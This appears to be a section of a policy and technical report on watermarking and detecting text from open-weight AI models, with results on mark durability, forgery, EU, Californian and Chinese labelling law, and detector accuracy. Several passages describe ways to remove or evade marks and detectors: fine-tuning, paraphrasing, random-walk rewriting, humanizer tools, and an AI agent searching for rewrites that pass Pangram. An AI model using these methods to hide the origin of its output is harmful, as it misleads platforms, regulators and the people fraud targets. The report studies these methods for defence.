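| cold | list 1 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| mild | both | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.30 | +0.40 |
| odd | neither | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.60 |

The score in the last column is the natural logarithm of the marked probability divided by the original one. To test a text, the developer runs both versions of the model over it and averages this score across its T tokens:

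LLR = (1/T) × Σ log(p_marked / p_original)

LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio. In the example, the LLR would average about +0.09 per word for the marked model and about −0.09 for the original. A single word is almost no evidence of which model wrote the text, but over 64 such word choices the totals would be around +5.5 and −5.8.

In the researchers' own tests on 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp detected at least 99.9 percent of watermarked texts at a 1 percent false positive rate. At similar text quality, GaussMark and a distilled green list detected 45 to 55 percent. The OpenStamp-watermarked model's accuracy on three standard benchmarks was statistically indistinguishable from the unmarked model's.

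However, the LLR test gives a weaker guarantee than a green-list count. The count has a known expected value in any unmarked text, whereas the typical LLR depends on where the text came from. As Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge, this means no single calculation gives a false positive rate that is valid for human prose, code and the output of other models alike. Testers have to measure the rate separately for each kind of text, as they would for a classifier.

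The developer must also keep the original table U private, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the mark. The method therefore cannot be used on models whose unmarked weights are already public, and an outside investigator cannot run the test without the developer's help.

### What survives when somebody alters the model

Most unsanctioned models have been altered, so a watermark in the weights is useful only if it survives alteration. Gloaguen and colleagues named this property durability and tested five watermarking methods for it on Llama-2-7B. They altered the watermarked models in ways that ordinary users do without trying to remove a watermark. They then generated 100 texts of 200 tokens from each altered model and measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

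Quantization, even at four bits per weight, and pruning, which sets the less important weights to zero, did little harm to the watermarks. Merging, which blends the weights of two models, weakened them more. After an equal blend with the unmarked original, detection ranged from 15 to 93 percent, depending on the watermarking method. The method with the 93 percent rate adds a separate component to the model, and a user could delete that component.

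Fine-tuning did the most damage. After 500 steps of further training on general web text, the five TPRs fell from between 81 and 99 percent to between 9 and 48 percent. The test also flags 5 percent of unmarked texts, so a TPR of 9 percent is close to useless. The marks held up better under LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, but after 2,500 steps of it on web text, the distilled green list's TPR had fallen to 52 percent.

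The newer methods do somewhat better, as intended. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked versions of LLaMA-3-8B on mathematics problems. After 300 steps, OpenMark's TPR was 0.70 at an FPR of 5 percent and 0.43 at an FPR of 1 percent. After 1,500 steps, the TPRs were 0.37 and 0.17. The best earlier methods in the comparison reached no more than 0.23 and 0.08. But a TPR of 0.17 at a 1 percent FPR is poor in practice, because if 1 percent of texts came from the model, only about one flag in seven would be right.

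*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, dated 2027 but published in November 2026) is the most recent test of OpenStamp. The researchers used 64-token texts and flagged a text when its scores added up to at least log 100 (about 4.6), meaning that the marked model was at least 100 times as likely as the original to produce it. Text from the original model can reach this threshold at most 1 percent of the time. Reducing the weights to eight bits or pruning 30 percent of them left the true positive rate between 85.6 and 94.8 percent, about the same as before the changes. Fine-tuning with LoRA for 500 steps cut it to 28.8 percent for Llama-2-7B and 11.6 percent for Mistral-7B.

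| Study and mark | Fine-tuning | Text length | FPR | TPR before | TPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, five methods | 500 steps, web text | 200 tokens | 5% | 81–99% | 9–48% |
| Xue and colleagues, OpenMark | 300 steps, mathematics | 200 tokens | 5% | 99% | 70% |
| | | | 1% | 92% | 43% |
| | 1,500 steps, mathematics | 200 tokens | 5% | 99% | 37% |
| | | | 1% | 92% | 17% |
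| Shekhar and colleagues, OpenStamp on Llama-2-7B | 500 steps, web text (LoRA) | 64 tokens | at most 1% | 94.8% | 28.8% |
| OpenStamp on Mistral-7B | 500 steps, web text (LoRA) | 64 tokens | at most 1% | 85.4% | 11.6% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the models, text lengths and training data differ. Shekhar's texts were a third as long as the others, which makes detection harder.

The OpenStamp mark also remained partly detectable after fine-tuning. Shekhar and colleagues left the table containing the mark untouched, but changes elsewhere in the model altered the hidden states, which shifted its choices away from high-scoring tokens. The AUC was still 0.975 for Llama and 0.930 for Mistral, so most texts from the altered models continued to score higher than unmarked ones, but they no longer reached a cut-off chosen for the unaltered model. A lower cut-off would catch many of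 them but weaken the guarantee of at most 1 percent false alarms. To choose the new cut-off well, an investigator would also have to know roughly how somebody had altered the model.

The study found no false positives among 500 texts for each model. By the rule of thumb from the previous section (3/500), this shows with 95 percent confidence only that the FPR is below about 0.6 percent. The paper's more cautious method puts the limit at 0.76 percent. All 500 texts came from the unmarked version of the same model, so the test didn't measure false positives on human writing. Xue and colleagues did check several sources. With a cut-off meant to give an FPR of 1 percent, OpenMark flagged 1.06 percent of human web texts, 1.28 percent of texts from the unmarked model and 0.82 percent of texts from an unrelated one.

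Someone who only wants an "uncensored" model might leave the watermark largely in place. Abliteration, one way to remove refusals, edits the weights in a much more limited way than general training does, though neither Gloaguen's nor Shekhar's experiments included it. Removing refusals by fine-tuning can take as few as 100 examples, whereas Shekhar's 500 steps covered about two million tokens.

One reason for doubt is that marks fade most in the kind of text used to fine-tune the model. After Bakshi and colleagues trained OpenStamp models to follow instructions, detection stayed at 100 percent on Llama's news texts but dropped to 70 percent on its answers to instructions. For a distilled green list, detection was 95 percent on news and 9 percent on answers. If refusal training has the same effect, the mark would be weakest in answers to harmful requests, which are the texts an investigator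 most wants to trace.

Distilling a watermark with more training text may help it survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green list into the small model GPT-2 using 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the true positive rate at a 1 percent false positive rate was up to 63 percent, compared with 47 percent for the usual method. This modest gain took more than 200 times as much training text, and doing the same for a large model would cost much more.

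### Rewriting the text

A person can also edit the model's output instead of the model. Light editing does little to hide the watermark in a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that if somebody who knew the full lists changed 200 words of a 1,000-token text in the most damaging way possible, z would still be about 6.3. This assumes the strict version of the scheme, in which every token starts out green.

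Paraphrasing by another model changes nearly every sentence, and its effect on detection depends heavily on how thorough it is. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B, with the false positive rate set at 1 percent. MarkTune's true positive rate was 98 percent on unaltered text, 84 percent after light paraphrasing, 83 percent after translation into another language and back, and 27 percent after heavy paraphrasing. The rate for a strong green-list watermark fell further, from nearly 100 percent to 32 percent after light paraphrasing and 3 percent after heavy paraphrasing.

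OpenStamp's choice of list depends more on meaning than on exact wording, which should help it survive paraphrasing. In its developers' tests, it still detected 91 percent of paraphrased Llama texts and 79 percent of paraphrased Mistral texts, compared with 76 and 73 percent without the matrix P. OpenMark's TPR fell to 32 percent after one round of paraphrasing by a recent model, Qwen3.5-9B, and to 17 percent after three. Because these tests used different paraphrasers, they can't show which watermark is more robust, but a watermark that survives an old or conservative paraphraser may not survive a current one.

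### The argument that no watermark can last

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that better design cannot solve the problem of watermark removal. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without noticeably spoiling the text, and weak if it resists only specified changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even when the attacker doesn't know the secret key or which scheme the developer used.

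Their first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a text answers the original request as well as the marked text did. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a long enough series of them could lead to any other good answer. Mathematicians call such a series a random walk, and say that it "mixes" once its position no longer depends on where it began.

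In the proof, the attacker starts from the marked text, makes small changes, and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the text is roughly a random good answer, unrelated to the one the model gave. Only the original text carried information about the secret key, so the final text is independent of the key. The detector therefore flags it no more often than it flags unmarked text, which must be rare for the watermark to be usable.

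The attacker doesn't have to preserve the text's meaning. A cheating student, for example, needs another essay that would earn the same grade, even if it makes different points. The attack fails when a request has only one good answer, but so does watermarking, because both depend on having many acceptable texts to choose from.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on three watermarks in texts from Llama-2-7B. For the green-list scheme, the average z score fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4's judgments favored the originals by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

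Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, reply that neither assumption holds well in practice. To test mixing, they took two original answers to the same request, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked other models which original it came from. The models eventually identified it in all 4,555 tests, so the altered text always remained traceable to its original. To test quality control, they compared automatic judges with people. The best judge scored only 77 percent on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Across three watermarks and seven ways of altering text, the attack removed the mark 26 percent of the time. The rate fell to about 10 percent when the researchers counted only texts that human reviewers found at least as good as the original.

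They also doubt that small changes can always connect one good answer to another. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time would mean passing through many muddled stories, and an attacker who rejected every muddled version would never complete the change.

This is a fair criticism of the theorem's assumptions, but the 10 percent figure understates the risk from a real attacker, who would choose the best method, because it averages over methods that hardly ever worked. Against one of the three watermarks, the best method removed the mark and kept the quality about 49 percent of the time, though this estimate is based on 20 reviewed texts. A text can also lose its mark while still being recognisably derived from the original, so slow mixing doesn't prove that the mark is safe. The cut-off in these tests would flag about 2 percent of unmarked texts. A platform that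 needed far fewer false alarms would use a stricter cut-off, which would miss more of the altered texts. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

The dispute matters less for open-weight models, because capable unmarked models are already on thousands of private computers. Both papers consider an attacker who has the marked text but no unmarked model of similar ability. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that somebody with such a model could ignore the marked text and generate a fresh answer. A weak mark can still be useful against people who don't bother to remove it or don't know it is there, including many who download a ready-made "uncensored" copy.

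### Marks that point to the wrong model

Removing a watermark protects the person who wrote the text, while forging one can make someone else look responsible. A forged mark on malicious text could damage the reputation of a company that runs a closed service. Gloaguen and colleagues argue, without testing it, that forgery is a less basic problem for open models, because anyone who wants harmful text with a model's mark can download the model and get it to write some.

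That reasoning is sound for the developer's reputation, but it creates a problem for policing. Suppose an approved open model carries a mark, and somebody uses it to write fraudulent messages. A platform could correctly identify the model from the mark, but if it blocked everything with that mark, it would mostly block innocent users. The developer of a closed service can give each customer's output a different mark, but an open model is usually one file that everybody downloads, so all its users' output carries the same mark.

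A mark can also end up on text from a different model. If the favoured tokens never change with context, an outsider with enough examples can work out the pattern and copy it, which is one reason OpenStamp switches among many lists. Copying can also be unintentional. When Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked model to imitate a marked one of the same design, the new model picked up most of the mark. A developer who trains a model on another's output might therefore copy its mark unknowingly, and an investigator could attribute the new model's text to the old one.

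A detector for one watermarked model seems to rarely flag text from another model with a separate watermark. Xue and colleagues put OpenMark into three models and tested each model's detector on texts from all three. The detectors flagged 91 to 92 percent of the texts from their own model and 0.4 to 1.3 percent of those from the others, close to the intended false positive rate of 1 percent. Zhao and colleagues found similarly low rates when they tested texts against the wrong key.

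Those false positive rates don't cover forgery. They assume that an innocent text is unrelated to the secret key, and a forger deliberately breaks that assumption. A z score of 6.5 rules out coincidence, but not someone copying the pattern. Publishing the detector makes forgery easier, because a forger can check each attempt. If the detector stays private, an accused developer has to trust whoever runs the test. To find out which model was used and who used it, an investigator would need evidence from outside the text, such as account records or the server that sent it.

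## Requiring watermarks by law, and which developers comply

A watermark exists only if the developer adds it, and developers have commercial reasons not to. OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT's text but decided against using it. According to *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), the company said that even a low false positive rate was a concern, that a mark might stigmatise non-native speakers who had used the tool legitimately, and that people could easily remove the mark. The paper also cites a survey in which 30 percent of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if its output carried a watermark. A company that marks its text while its rivals don't may lose customers, which is an argument for a law that binds all of them, such as the one the European Union now has.

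### What Article 50(2) covers

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name. Providers' methods must be effective, reliable, robust to alteration and interoperable with those of other providers, "as far as this is technically feasible". The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

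The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude from marking source code, very short outputs, messages that only machines read, and an agent's web requests and browser actions. A phishing email written by AI would need a mark, but the code and commands that a hacking agent sends to a server would not. The article is meant to protect people from being deceived by what they see, hear or read, so it offers little help in tracing agents.

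### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

The law doesn't prescribe a marking technique, but *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues that the European Commission published in June 2026, does. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance. Other companies must justify their own methods and, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), may face more requests for information.

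Signatories must apply two layers of marking to images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF. One is metadata, a digitally signed record attached to the file that identifies the content as AI-generated. The other is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, which can remain when somebody strips the metadata. Free-form text, such as a paragraph pasted into a message, has no file to hold metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though watermarks are less reliable near that length than in very long text.

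Signatories must also provide a free way to detect their marks, although smaller providers may charge heavy users. Because text watermarks can give misleading results, signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers. The restriction hinders forgers but can leave an accused person unable to repeat the test. The Code provides for a digitally signed copy of any result, which would at least let the accused confirm which text was tested and when.

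Someone with an unfamiliar text doesn't know whose detector to try, so signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can use a standard way to query each other's detectors, a publicly readable signal in the content that identifies the right detector, a shared detection service, or something comparable.

The Code requires "low error rates" but sets no numerical limit. A detector could therefore satisfy the Code and still make too many errors to justify drastic steps such as cutting off a shared server.

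### How the duty to mark open weights became optional

According to the guidelines, Article 50 applies to AI systems and not to models on their own, so it covers an open-source chatbot but not a file of weights. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model's weights, a company builds a customer-service chatbot on them, and somebody else fine-tunes them to offer an "uncensored" writing service. The company and the person running the writing service are both providers and must mark their output if they operate in the EU, but the laboratory has no such duty. Responsibility for marking the altered model's output therefore falls on the person running the writing service, whom the authorities are least likely to find.

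The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, would also have involved the laboratory, by suggesting that open-weight models carry "structural" marks encoded in the weights during training (Cooley, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*, 2025). WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, later urged the drafters to keep this measure. The final Code only encourages developers to add watermarks at the model level, which the law firm Slaughter and May calls a significant change.

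The durability results partly support leaving the measure out, since a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning disabled most of the marks researchers tested. But those marks usually survived quantization, so a compulsory mark could still have covered many people who download a model and run it without further training. The final Code lets each developer decide whether to include a mark.

The Code's rule against removing marks is also weaker for open models. Signatories must normally prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata markings. For open-source models and systems, they need only say in the documentation that leaving the markings in place is good practice. The rule covers only metadata, so it does not protect watermarks in free-form text.

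### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed Section 1, the part of the Code for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list, though the Chinese computer maker Lenovo is. In the comparisons described earlier, Moonshot had the best open-weight model overall, Amazon had the best American open-weight model, and Z.ai had the open-weight model that was best at hacking. The Code's largest gap is therefore among the models most useful to someone who wants a capable private copy.

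Signing is voluntary, but a Chinese company that offers a chatbot in the EU must mark its output either way. Amazon had already put imperceptible watermarks in images and offered a public detector when Fábrega and colleagues surveyed the industry in September 2025.

Signing the Code also doesn't prove that a company complies. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the November list predates the deadline for existing systems. In September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only one of the six large signatories, Google, that had deployed a text watermark. aicentral's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* reports an audit of 50 generative systems, carried out before the Code was final, that found invisible watermarks in only eight. These findings can't show what the companies do now, but they suggest that many had a lot of work to do. A regulator could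 check compliance by generating a sample of long texts with each service and running them through that service's detector.

Google, Meta and Mistral also publish open weights, so some of their models' output would be unmarked even if they complied fully. Their commitments cover the systems they offer, and the Code doesn't require them to build a mark into the weights that other people download.

### What a missing watermark can tell an investigator

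A text may lack a watermark because a person wrote it, because it is too short to carry one, because it came from a model that doesn't add one, or because editing removed it. Suppose a platform examines 1,000 long texts, of which people wrote 500, services that add watermarks produced 300, and models that don't produced 200. If the detectors flag 90 percent of the watermarked texts and nothing else, they flag 270. Of the remaining 730, machines wrote 230, or 32 percent. The lack of a detected watermark therefore raises the probability that a person wrote a text from 50 to 68 percent, which is far from proof.

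Now suppose the texts are suspected fraud, with 500 written by humans and 500 generated by people who chose unmarked AI models. The detectors find no watermarks, so the chance that any given text came from a machine is still 50 percent. A missing watermark is least informative about people who have a reason to avoid watermarks, and they are the main targets of a search for unsanctioned systems.

Watermarks in the output of sanctioned models can still help with that search by ruling out text from those models. In the earlier example of a million texts, a general AI-text classifier flagged 170,000 texts from sanctioned models along with 8,500 from the target. Suppose the platform first ran a watermark test that found 90 percent of the sanctioned texts, and set those aside. The classifier would then flag only about 17,000 sanctioned texts, and precision would rise from below 5 percent to roughly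 a third, assuming the classifier flagged little human writing.

This works only if most approved systems carry marks, and it gives criminals a new reason to forge them. If a fraudster copied an approved company's watermark, a platform would set aside the fraudster's messages as legitimate. Platforms should therefore check text without an approved mark first, but still investigate marked text if other evidence, such as complaints from victims, points to it.

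### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, enacted in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, requires large providers to embed hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and supply a public detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. The law does not require providers to mark generated text, although its definition of generative AI includes text.

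The Californian law goes further than the EU's in dealing with people who alter models. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them to keep the disclosure function working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. Revocation gives the provider a legal claim but doesn't delete a downloaded copy. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, postponed the law's start to 2 August 2026 and added a rule for websites that offer model weights or source code for download. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly provide a generative system that lacks the required disclosures. Regulators can find the operator of a public model library even when the people who upload to it are anonymous. The rule would do little about copies already on private computers or shared directly between users.

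China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They require online services to put visible labels on some generated content, including text, and to record its origin in the file's metadata. They encourage but do not require watermarks. Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata and warn readers when they find or suspect AI generation. The measures also forbid maliciously removing, altering or forging the labels, or supplying tools for doing so.

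Chinese developers that haven't signed the European Code can still have labelling duties at home. But those duties fall mainly on online services, so a person who runs a Chinese open-weight model on a private computer gets output that no service has labelled. A visible label is also lost when somebody copies only the text beneath it.

### Where the laws and the technology part

Fábrega and colleagues examined 43 bills and laws, plus six other policy documents, nearly all American, from January 2022 to January 2025. Only seven of the 43 had become law. Twenty-six required the user to disclose that content was AI-generated, usually in political advertising. Fourteen put the duty on the provider instead.

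Bills that put the duty on providers tended to require a watermark on every output, which is impossible when the output is too short, such as when a model is asked only to name a vowel. Some laws also require more information than a watermark can hold. California requires disclosures to include details such as the date and time of creation. These fit easily into metadata, but a text watermark can typically carry only a few bits.

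Only two of the 14 bills that called for hidden marks mentioned how anyone would detect them. Read literally, the other 12 would accept a watermark that nobody could detect. Ten of the 43 documents required marks to resist removal, but none dealt with false positives or forgery. Seven bills would have banned removing disclosures, which might have made it a crime to compress an image or study how well a watermark survives.

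The European Code avoids several of these mistakes. It exempts very short text, requires a detector for every mark, and requires signatories to test for false alarms and for attempts to copy a mark. It doesn't explain how such rules could work for open models, including those released before a law existed, a problem Fábrega and colleagues also raise. They conclude that every current watermark for open models is trivially removable and that a better one may not be feasible. "Trivially" is too strong for a mark built into the weights, though it is accurate for one that depends on a separate program.

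No law can add a watermark to model weights that people have already downloaded. To recognise text from those copies, an investigator has to rely on traits that nobody added deliberately. Under the Code, such "forensic" detection is optional because the drafters did not consider the methods mature enough to meet the law's standards.

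## Recognising AI text that carries no watermark

An altered open-weight model seldom leaves a usable watermark, but detectors may still recognise its text as machine-written. Some detectors are trained on examples of human and machine text, and others measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The best detectors now make very few mistakes on ordinary chatbot prose, but they do much worse on text from new or fine-tuned models, which anyone searching for unsanctioned systems is likely to encounter.

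### Learning from examples

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built classifiers in the usual way:

1. They collected 34,925 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, years before ChatGPT.
2. They had language models reduce 4,000 of these to key points and write new abstracts from the points. Both versions cover the same research, so a classifier can't succeed by learning which topics people write about.
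3. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model with 125 million parameters, to tell the machine versions from the originals, and kept back a fifth of the papers for testing.
4. They scored the other 30,925 abstracts and set the cut-off at the score that 1 percent of them exceeded.

They also converted all quotation marks and dashes to one plain format. Otherwise the classifier might have learned how the journal's database prints punctuation instead of how people write.

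Pangram, a commercial detector, uses the same approach on millions of texts. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes an added step called "hard negative mining", which means repeatedly finding texts that the current version classifies poorly and training on more texts like them.

Training a classifier to recognise a model's text requires samples from that model or one with a similar style, but not the model's weights or even its name. Someone who runs a private model has no reason to supply those samples.

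### Measuring predictability

The other design avoids this problem by using existing language models to measure the text. A text's perplexity alone is too crude a measure. *DACTYL* (2025) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector that sees only the answer will give it a high perplexity, because the words are hard to predict without the prompt, even though a machine wrote them.

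Hans and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, correct for this by comparing the text's perplexity with the perplexity to be expected in that context. Their detector, Binoculars, runs two language models over a text of L tokens. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the next token, it calculates:

log PPL = −(1/L) Σ log p₁(actual token)

log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σ [ Σ p₁(v) × log p₂(v) ]

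Binoculars score = log PPL / log X-PPL

The outer sums run over the positions in the text, and the inner sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. The first quantity is the average surprise of the words the writer used. The second, called cross-perplexity, is the average surprise that model 2 assigns to words drawn from model 1.

Suppose that only three words are possible at some position. Model 1 gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and model 2 gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected surprise is 0.83. The most likely word has a surprise of 0.36 and the least likely 2.30. A writer who keeps choosing the most likely word will get a low ratio of actual to expected surprise, which suggests that the text was written by a machine.

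The capybara story and a person's letter about the weather might both have an average surprise of 3.0, and so the same perplexity. If the models' predictions give an expected surprise of 3.6 for the story and 2.8 for the letter, the ratios of actual to expected surprise would differ, at 0.83 and 1.07.

Binoculars needs no text from the model it is trying to detect. It assumes that the model writes in the same predictable way as its two reference models, an assumption that has become less reliable. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Binoculars and three other public detectors, without further training, on rewrites by 23 model versions. Every detector missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites. Binoculars' accuracy also depends on the choice of reference models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that Binoculars had an AUC of only 0.702 on English text when it ran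 on Qwen2.5-7B, and dropped that setup from its analysis.

Trained classifiers now score almost perfectly on RAID, a 2024 benchmark that showed how easily earlier detectors failed. *MELD* (2026) reports that its open classifier, also called MELD, catches 99 percent of RAID's machine texts at a 1 percent false positive rate, even when some are disguised. Binoculars catches 70 percent of the undisguised ones.

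### Accuracy on ordinary chatbot prose

Jabarian and Imas (*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, 2025) tested commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. They had four leading models write a passage to match each one. Epoch AI ran a similar test in 2026 with 495 passages by 99 established authors. It gave newer models either a plain request, such as one for a short story about a lost dog, or five passages by one author and an instruction to imitate that author's style.

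| Detector | Human text flagged, Jabarian and Imas | Machine text missed, Jabarian and Imas | Human text flagged, Epoch AI | Plain machine text missed, Epoch AI | Imitations missed, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

The ranges cover the four models in the 2025 test, with each detector's cut-off at 0.5. Imitation worked best in scientific writing, where the detectors missed 24 to 29 percent of passages. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated scientists, Pangram missed 48 percent, though that figure is based on only 33 passages.

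General-purpose models can now recognise AI text as well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading models one document at a time and asked who had written it. Across 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 percent of the fully machine-written ones, the same share as Pangram 4.1. On 9,687 English texts known to be human-written, Carbon wrongly flagged one as AI text and Pangram flagged none.

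By the rule of three, no errors in 9,687 texts supports an FPR below about 0.03 percent. That would meet the 0.043 percent limit for suspending an account under the earlier cost assumptions. But those texts came from public datasets, and one of the paper's authors works for Pangram. Carbon also flagged 0.5 percent of the news articles that were published after the models came out and that Pangram classified as human. Either some of those flags were false or Pangram had missed some machine text, and it is hard to tell which.

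The general-purpose models are also cheaper. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. At those rates, the platform with a million texts would pay $27,000 or $376,000. This is one detection job where closed models' lead over open-weight models matters. The best open-weight model in a smaller test, Kimi K3.1 Pro, judged authorship correctly 83 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

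Using such a model puts privacy at risk. Fable 5.2 could also identify the account behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments from the text alone. A platform that scanned posts with it could unintentionally identify anonymous users who had written their posts without AI.

### Short texts and edited texts

Fraudulent messages and social media posts are often short, which gives a detector little text to analyse. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of human-written product reviews and 2.5 percent of human-written restaurant reviews as AI-generated. The higher rate is almost 60 times the false-positive limit for suspending an account. Originality.ai rejected some of these passages without scoring them, which is inconvenient but avoids false accusations.

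Measuring a detector's accuracy on edited text first requires deciding how much AI editing makes a text count as machine prose. The datasets that Desai and colleagues used count a person's text as machine prose if a model has revised it at all, even when a typical revision changed only 2 percent of the words. Leading closed models gave the expected answer for 77 to 81 percent of texts with human ideas and machine prose. Pangram reports AI assistance only when the changes exceed a threshold. A 2 percent change would matter to a bank that wants to know whether staff pasted confidential letters into an unapproved chatbot, but probably not to a platform looking for automated fraud.

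Other edits are meant to deceive. When Jabarian and Imas put their machine passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Pangram's makers say its newest version catches 98.83 percent of text from 13 such tools, according to The Decoder (2026). In a paper for a 2026 security conference, however, Patrick Traynor and his co-authors called commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts", the University of Florida (2026) reports.

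### New models and altered models

Nakajima and Mizuno tested how well detectors recognise text from models released after the detectors were trained. They trained classifiers only on earlier models from the same company and set the false positive rate at 1 percent. The classifiers still caught at least 85 percent of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6 percent for GPT-5 and 3.8 percent for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta.

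These two models differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. Across all pairs of versions, the more two models' word frequencies differed, the worse a detector trained on one performed on the other's text. A defender could therefore sample a new model's writing, compare its vocabulary with that of older models, and decide whether to retrain the detector. This works for a published model but not for a private one whose output nobody has identified.

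Training on all 23 versions doesn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers ran 23 classifiers, one for each version, and treated an abstract as machine-written if any of them flagged it, they caught nearly all the machine text but wrongly flagged 11.9 percent of the human abstracts. If 1 percent of abstracts were machine-written, about one flag in 13 would be correct. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8 percent of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

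Pangram also accepted more missed AI text in exchange for fewer false alarms. Version 3.3.2, which the company has since retired, flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts as AI-written. It missed 6.5 percent of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 79.8 percent of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer. Rewrites of human abstracts are harder to spot than text that a model composes from scratch, so these figures overstate how much of the latter Pangram would have missed.

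Altered models pose a deeper problem, because detectors seem to recognise a chatbot's style more than machine authorship itself. Developers train a base model to predict existing text, then "post-train" it to behave as a helpful assistant. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had both kinds of model continue the same human-written passages. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5 percent of the assistants' continuations and 9.2 percent of the base models'. For GPTZero, another detector, the figures were 84.5 and 2.9 percent.

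Developers of open-weight models often publish the base model as well as the assistant. A base model is awkward to use because it continues text instead of following instructions, but further training can make a model useful and give it a human style. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) cites an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which Pangram detected only 3 percent of text from models fine-tuned to write like a particular author. Pangram detected 90 percent in Epoch AI's test, where the models had only seen a few samples.

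Fine-tuning is especially effective at evading detection in short posts. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested idealised detectors, trained on the same kind of text they had to identify, on tweets. They perfectly identified tweets that unmodified models generated from only a topic, but their accuracy was nearly 30 percentage points lower against the best fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. Human readers also did worse against the fine-tuned model because they looked for formal language and too many hashtags, which it no longer produced.

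Removing only a model's refusals may leave its chatbot writing style intact. Detectors might then work about as well on its text as on the original model's, but none of these experiments included an abliterated model.

### A game with no last move

Ren and colleagues describe detection as a repeated game. A defender publishes a detector, and an evader can test text against it until something passes. The defender collects examples of the new text, retrains the detector and republishes it. The detector stays fixed while the evader tests against it, whereas the defender is always training on text from the previous round.

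The researchers ran the test on scientific abstracts generated by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Pangram caught 96 percent of the plainly generated abstracts. An AI agent then searched for a way to rewrite them to evade detection, and Pangram caught 27 percent of the rewritten versions. The researchers repeated the test with their own classifier, which they retrained after each round on all the machine text so far. By the third round, it caught 49 percent of the newest disguised text. The agent needed more attempts as the classifier improved, but it succeeded in every round.

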